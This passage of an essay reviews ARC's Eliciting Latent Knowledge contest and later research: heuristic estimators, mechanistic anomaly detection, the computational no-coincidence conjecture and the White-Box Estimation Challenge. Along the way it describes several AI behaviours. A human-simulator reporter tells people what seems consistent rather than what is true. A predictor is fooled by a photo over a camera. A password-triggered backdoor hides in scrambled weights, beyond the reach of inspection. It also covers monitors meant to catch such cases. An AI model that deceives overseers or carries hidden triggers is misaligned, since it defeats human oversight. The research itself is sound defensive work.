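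The rule makes sense for a research project, because a second submission of a broken idea is worth little. It was harder on people who needed a few weeks to understand the problem and had to keep up with the comments while they worked, though ARC did announce it in advance.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged "slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest", and said it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes. It didn't say which half was stricter. If the final totals include the first round, ARC paid about $2,300 per proposal for the first 30 and about $1,200 per proposal for the other 167. The drop could reflect a stricter standard later in the contest, but early entrants may also have been better prepared, and later ones had more counterexamples to beat.

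One of the judgment calls concerned entries that let the reporter choose which activations to read. ARC found it ambiguous whether the familiar counterexample to these entries counted as new, but it usually didn't have to decide, because most of them contained other ingredients that took more work to break.

Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. For that purpose, a judge's impression of how somebody thinks may matter more than a consistent threshold. Relying on that impression is less satisfactory for entrants who wanted to know whether their strategy worked. ARC told them that not winning wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value, and that it didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

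## Did ARC's own later proposals meet the requirement?

ARC's favorite idea in the ELK report, finding out *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, was too vague to have qualified for ARC's own prize. Christiano and colleagues called it probably the approach they were most excited about, but also "unfortunately pretty vague." Elsewhere in the report, they write that when they try to make an idea more precise and can't, they count that as a failure they can learn from.

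### Reasons for consistency

People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because some internal structure in the predictor represents diamonds as staying where they are. The human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story about the video that a person would find consistent. If both reporters give consistent answers, a penalty on inconsistency can't distinguish them, but a penalty that depends on why their answers are consistent might.

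ARC first had to say what a reason is. Christiano and colleagues think of it as a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and checking whether the answers are consistent. There is a much shorter reason if one neuron represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a large weight connects them. They also considered three definitions without choosing between them: a chain of local relationships, a fact about conditional independence, and the part of a relationship that holds for every input.

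ARC also had to say what training would do with a reason, and sketched three uses:

- Prefer reporters with simpler reasons. The simulator's reason should be longer, because it has to explain the patterns in the video first and then how human inference turns them into consistent answers.
- Prefer reasons that depend on facts about the predictor over reasons that depend on facts about the reporter. ARC didn't know how to define this difference.
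- Treat the reason as evidence for a hypothesis H, that the predictor and the human are describing the same world and the reporter matches up the parts correctly.

The third use can be written with Bayes' rule:

odds of H after finding the reason = odds of H before × P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter).

Suppose the odds of H start at one in a million. If the reason is 10 million times more likely under H than for a random reporter, the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of H. The simulator's machinery for finding consistent stories would produce them whether or not H was true, so for the simulator the likelihood ratio should be near 1 and the odds should barely change.

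A breaker can't do much to attack any of this. The obvious attack on the first use is to make the predictor so large that the translator's reason becomes longer than the simulator's. Whether that works depends on how the length of each reason grows with the size of the predictor, and ARC hadn't defined that length.

### Estimates that arguments can change

In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu took up the first gap in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They wanted a formal account of reasoning that is weaker than proof but still deductive. Its basic move is to assume, until somebody gives an argument to the contrary, that two quantities X and Y are unrelated:

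E[XY] = E[X] E[Y].

ARC called the object it was looking for a heuristic estimator. It takes in a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a number. As an invented example, suppose x is picked at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000, and the quantity is the probability that x and x + 2 are both odd. Each is odd half the time, so with no arguments the estimator returns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Given the argument that adding 2 never changes whether a number is odd, it should return 0.5.

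The paper listed properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and a proof that a quantity can't be negative should rule out a negative estimate. No existing candidate had all the properties, and the main open problem was whether any estimator could accept the good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. So the paper specified a general estimator but gave no algorithm for it. An appendix did give an algorithm, cumulant propagation, for circuits that add and multiply.

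*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an Alignment Research Center post in which the researcher Michael Winer speaks only for himself, gives a later example of how such an estimator might resist misleading evidence. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

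The first eight values are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to −2. Taking them as typical would give an estimated average of −2/8 = −0.25. Winer's estimator starts from zero, on the assumption that the two values are about equally common. It treats different numbers as uncorrelated, so the first eight values don't affect its estimate of the rest, and the estimated average moves only to −2/2³⁰, or about −0.000000002. Even if an opponent revealed the values of a million numbers chosen because their value was +1, the estimate would rise to only about 0.0009.

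Winer concedes that this estimator could be terrible if its two assumptions were false. ARC holds that some argument would then explain the failure, and that giving the estimator that argument could correct the estimate. This position is hard to attack, because a breaker who finds a bad estimate has only shown that an argument was missing.

### Was the output produced in the normal way?

Also in 2022, ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which addresses the second gap. It has a clear outline:

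1. Collect inputs on which people trust the model's behavior.
2. Find an explanation of that behavior in terms of the model's internal workings.
3. On a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the output. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

In the SmartVault, the predictor normally forecasts a video of a diamond because it represents a diamond in front of the camera. If a plan puts a photograph over the lens, the predictor forecasts the same video for a different reason. An alarm triggered by that difference would be enough to reject the plan, so nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

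Steps 2 and 3 only describe what the missing parts should achieve. One explanation of the trusted videos might be that the camera shows whatever diamond-shaped pattern of light reaches it, which covers the photograph too. A stricter one might mention the usual light bulb, so replacing the bulb would raise an alarm. The builder can ask for a stricter explanation if the breaker brings up the photograph, and a looser one if the breaker brings up the bulb. An unspecified stopping time gave the builder the same escape in the earlier example.

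In 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that he couldn't begin to articulate how the method would work. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly put the idea on hold while it worked on explaining why models get a low loss at all.

### A conjecture with a quantifier in every place

ARC was more precise about the belief behind these proposals, that surprising behavior always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had stated it informally, saying that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents a formal version that ARC worked out in 2023.

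It concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without ever sending two inputs to the same output. The coincidence, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end this way, and for a random-looking circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

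For n = 2 this is about 1%, and for n = 10 it is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as the one that flips every bit. The conjecture is that a fast (polynomial-time) checking program V exists that takes a circuit C and a piece of advice π, and satisfies two conditions:

- Whenever P(C) is true, some reasonably short π makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

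ARC had already broken two earlier versions. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed because many natural ways of drawing random circuits mostly produce circuits with a constant output, so there was nothing surprising to explain. V could also do its job without advice by trying a few random inputs. In the second version, the coincidence was that a circuit with many more inputs than possible outputs never outputs all zeros. This stopped V from relying on a few random inputs but did not solve the problem of constant outputs. As far as ARC knows, reversible circuits solve both problems.

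ARC had also tested the idea on counting triangles in a graph, where it was true for an uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended that result to larger polygons and to matrix permanents, so ARC concluded that these settings weren't rich enough and moved to circuits.

Here the game works as ARC intended, because each version was exact enough for someone to find its flaw, and each flaw led to a specific repair. The 99% is exact too, though a commenter called it arbitrary and was told in reply that it was indeed a somewhat lazy choice. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement about short proofs that ARC and most complexity theorists believe is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

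According to the reply, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, but nobody in the discussion gave a counterexample. Even a proof might not give ARC what it wants, because V could satisfy both conditions without the advice describing any structure in the circuit. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. The conjecture also applies only to circuits and doesn't cover how to find the advice.

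### Obstacles, and a new goal

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined obstacles to ARC's overall plan in a 2025 series of posts, which ARC announced on its site. Someone at ARC replied that the posts described the plan, the common objections and ARC's usual answers well. They said the best case for the research rested instead on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Such a framework would probably be useful for something even if the overall plan failed.

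Winer wrote his post partly because the agenda had moved on since then. One serious obstacle it explains is strong scrambling, which most cryptographers consider possible. A scrambled program's code would reveal nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain 128-bit password. A random guess at the password succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries, so testing won't find it. If the model's weights were scrambled in this way, studying them wouldn't help either.

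ARC proposes to watch the model during training and record each new piece of structure as gradient descent adds it, before anything can hide it. The estimator would then use this record as advice. This is a reasonable reply to the breaker, but it isn't yet an algorithm. Winer says ARC has neither a complete way of encoding structure nor a single non-trivial example that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

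ARC has made more progress on another problem, which is that nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help. Winer's solution uses samples to learn about the world but doesn't trust samples of the model's behavior. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and a model fails on inputs above 3. If 100 samples average 0 and none exceeds 3, counting failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero. Using the samples only to estimate the mean, and then calculating the failure rate from the curve, gives 0.00135.

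By then ARC had a more specific goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The paper illustrates the hoped-for gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ cases, so one would need about that many random trials to see it. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability from about 3 million samples and multiply the estimates.

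The new goal rests on a belief called the matching sampling principle. In Winer's version, for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. Neyman and colleagues accurately call the principle a "semi-formalization", since "mechanistic" has no definition. Winer explains the word with a rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, and warns that readers won't get a complete sense of the concept.

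A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could itself formally define mechanistic interpretability. But it can't do that alone, because it already uses the word "mechanistic". Without a definition, a breaker who found a network where sampling seemed unbeatable would also have to argue about which rival methods count as mechanistic.

### An algorithm and a theorem

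ARC no longer needs the general principle for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs. Sampling does this by running the network on many inputs and averaging the outputs.

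Their method doesn't run the network. For example, a neuron might receive two independent inputs from the standard bell curve, with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. If the neuron then replaces negative values with zero, as the ReLU function does, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

In later layers the values no longer follow an exact bell curve, and neurons that share inputs are correlated. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The user picks a maximum order K, and the algorithm updates the cumulants up to order K layer by layer until it reaches the output. Wu and colleagues implemented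 and analyzed this method, which comes from the 2022 appendix.

The analysis revealed a fault that would have been easy to miss in a verbal description. The simple version of the algorithm cuts off an infinite sum at each layer. For two different neurons, the dropped terms shrink as the network gets wider, because the neurons' covariance is typically about 1/√n in a network of width n. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink, so when the same neuron is repeated, the error from cutting off the sum doesn't vanish as width grows. Wu and colleagues changed how the algorithm handles repeated neurons and, for odd K, added one more tracked number. When they removed both changes, the error stopped falling with width, as the theory predicted.

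With the changes, they prove that for a fixed number of layers, and for fixed functions that are polynomials, the method reaches a small enough target error ε in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the saving is a factor of n, apart from constants. They tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method compared with sampling |
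|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

It also did well on rare events. In a network with four hidden layers, its relative error stayed under 30% for events with a probability of about 2 in a million, using as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. With that much compute, sampling does worse than guessing zero.

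By ARC's old standard this is a finished proposal. Anyone can pick a width, a depth and a K and check whether the method fails, as Wu and colleagues did when they reported the losses at eight layers. But the paper solves a much easier problem than ELK. Its guarantees cover only random networks, which have not learned anything that could be elicited. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result for random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, following a network through training, to be much harder.

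*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar ARC methods for some other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logic formulas and estimating random permanents.

### A benchmark that favored the other side

In 2026 ARC opened the same problem to the public again, this time with a score that a computer could calculate. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asked for the lowest error within a limit on computation and allowed any method. ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely.

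In the warm-up round, the networks had 8 hidden layers, and the leading entries seemed to combine ARC's own method with small learned networks. Phase 1 used 32 layers at the same width of 256, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

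In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026), a participant, surveyed the published methods with help from a language model. The survey reports that one team improved on ARC's mechanistic approach, cutting the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's K = 3 version. The team's error was still 7.94 times that of a sampling method that chose its inputs in a balanced pattern.

Another entrant tested whole families of ideas by giving an estimator the true value of some internal quantity and measuring how much that helped. As jamesrahenry explains, the result limits how well any method that works by improving that quantity can do, including methods nobody has thought of. An estimator given the exact mean and covariance at every layer would have placed about fifth on the leaderboard at the time. ARC's breaker had used the same argument on paper against the AI assistants.

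The Phase 1 result is evidence against ARC's expectation, but it doesn't refute it, because the expectation is about the best possible algorithm and a leaderboard ranks only those that people have submitted. The result is also consistent with the theorem, which applies to wide networks with a fixed number of layers. ARC got this evidence within months because the challenge had a definite score. Changing the network is a fair way to direct research, but if mechanistic methods won on wider, shallower networks, that wouldn't change the 32-layer result.

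The score was exactly defined but still needed repairs. ARC had warned that its tool for counting computation was hackable. Organizers removed two leading Phase 1 entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain, and Phase 2 banned all computation outside the tool. ARC also awards a separate prize, at its own discretion, for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that it is most interested in "mechanistic" methods, so the undefined word still affects who wins that prize.

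Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he reduces the agenda to two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He calls this a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. The post describes what success would require, including explanations that ARC can find automatically for trained models, but doesn't name a result that would make ARC give up.
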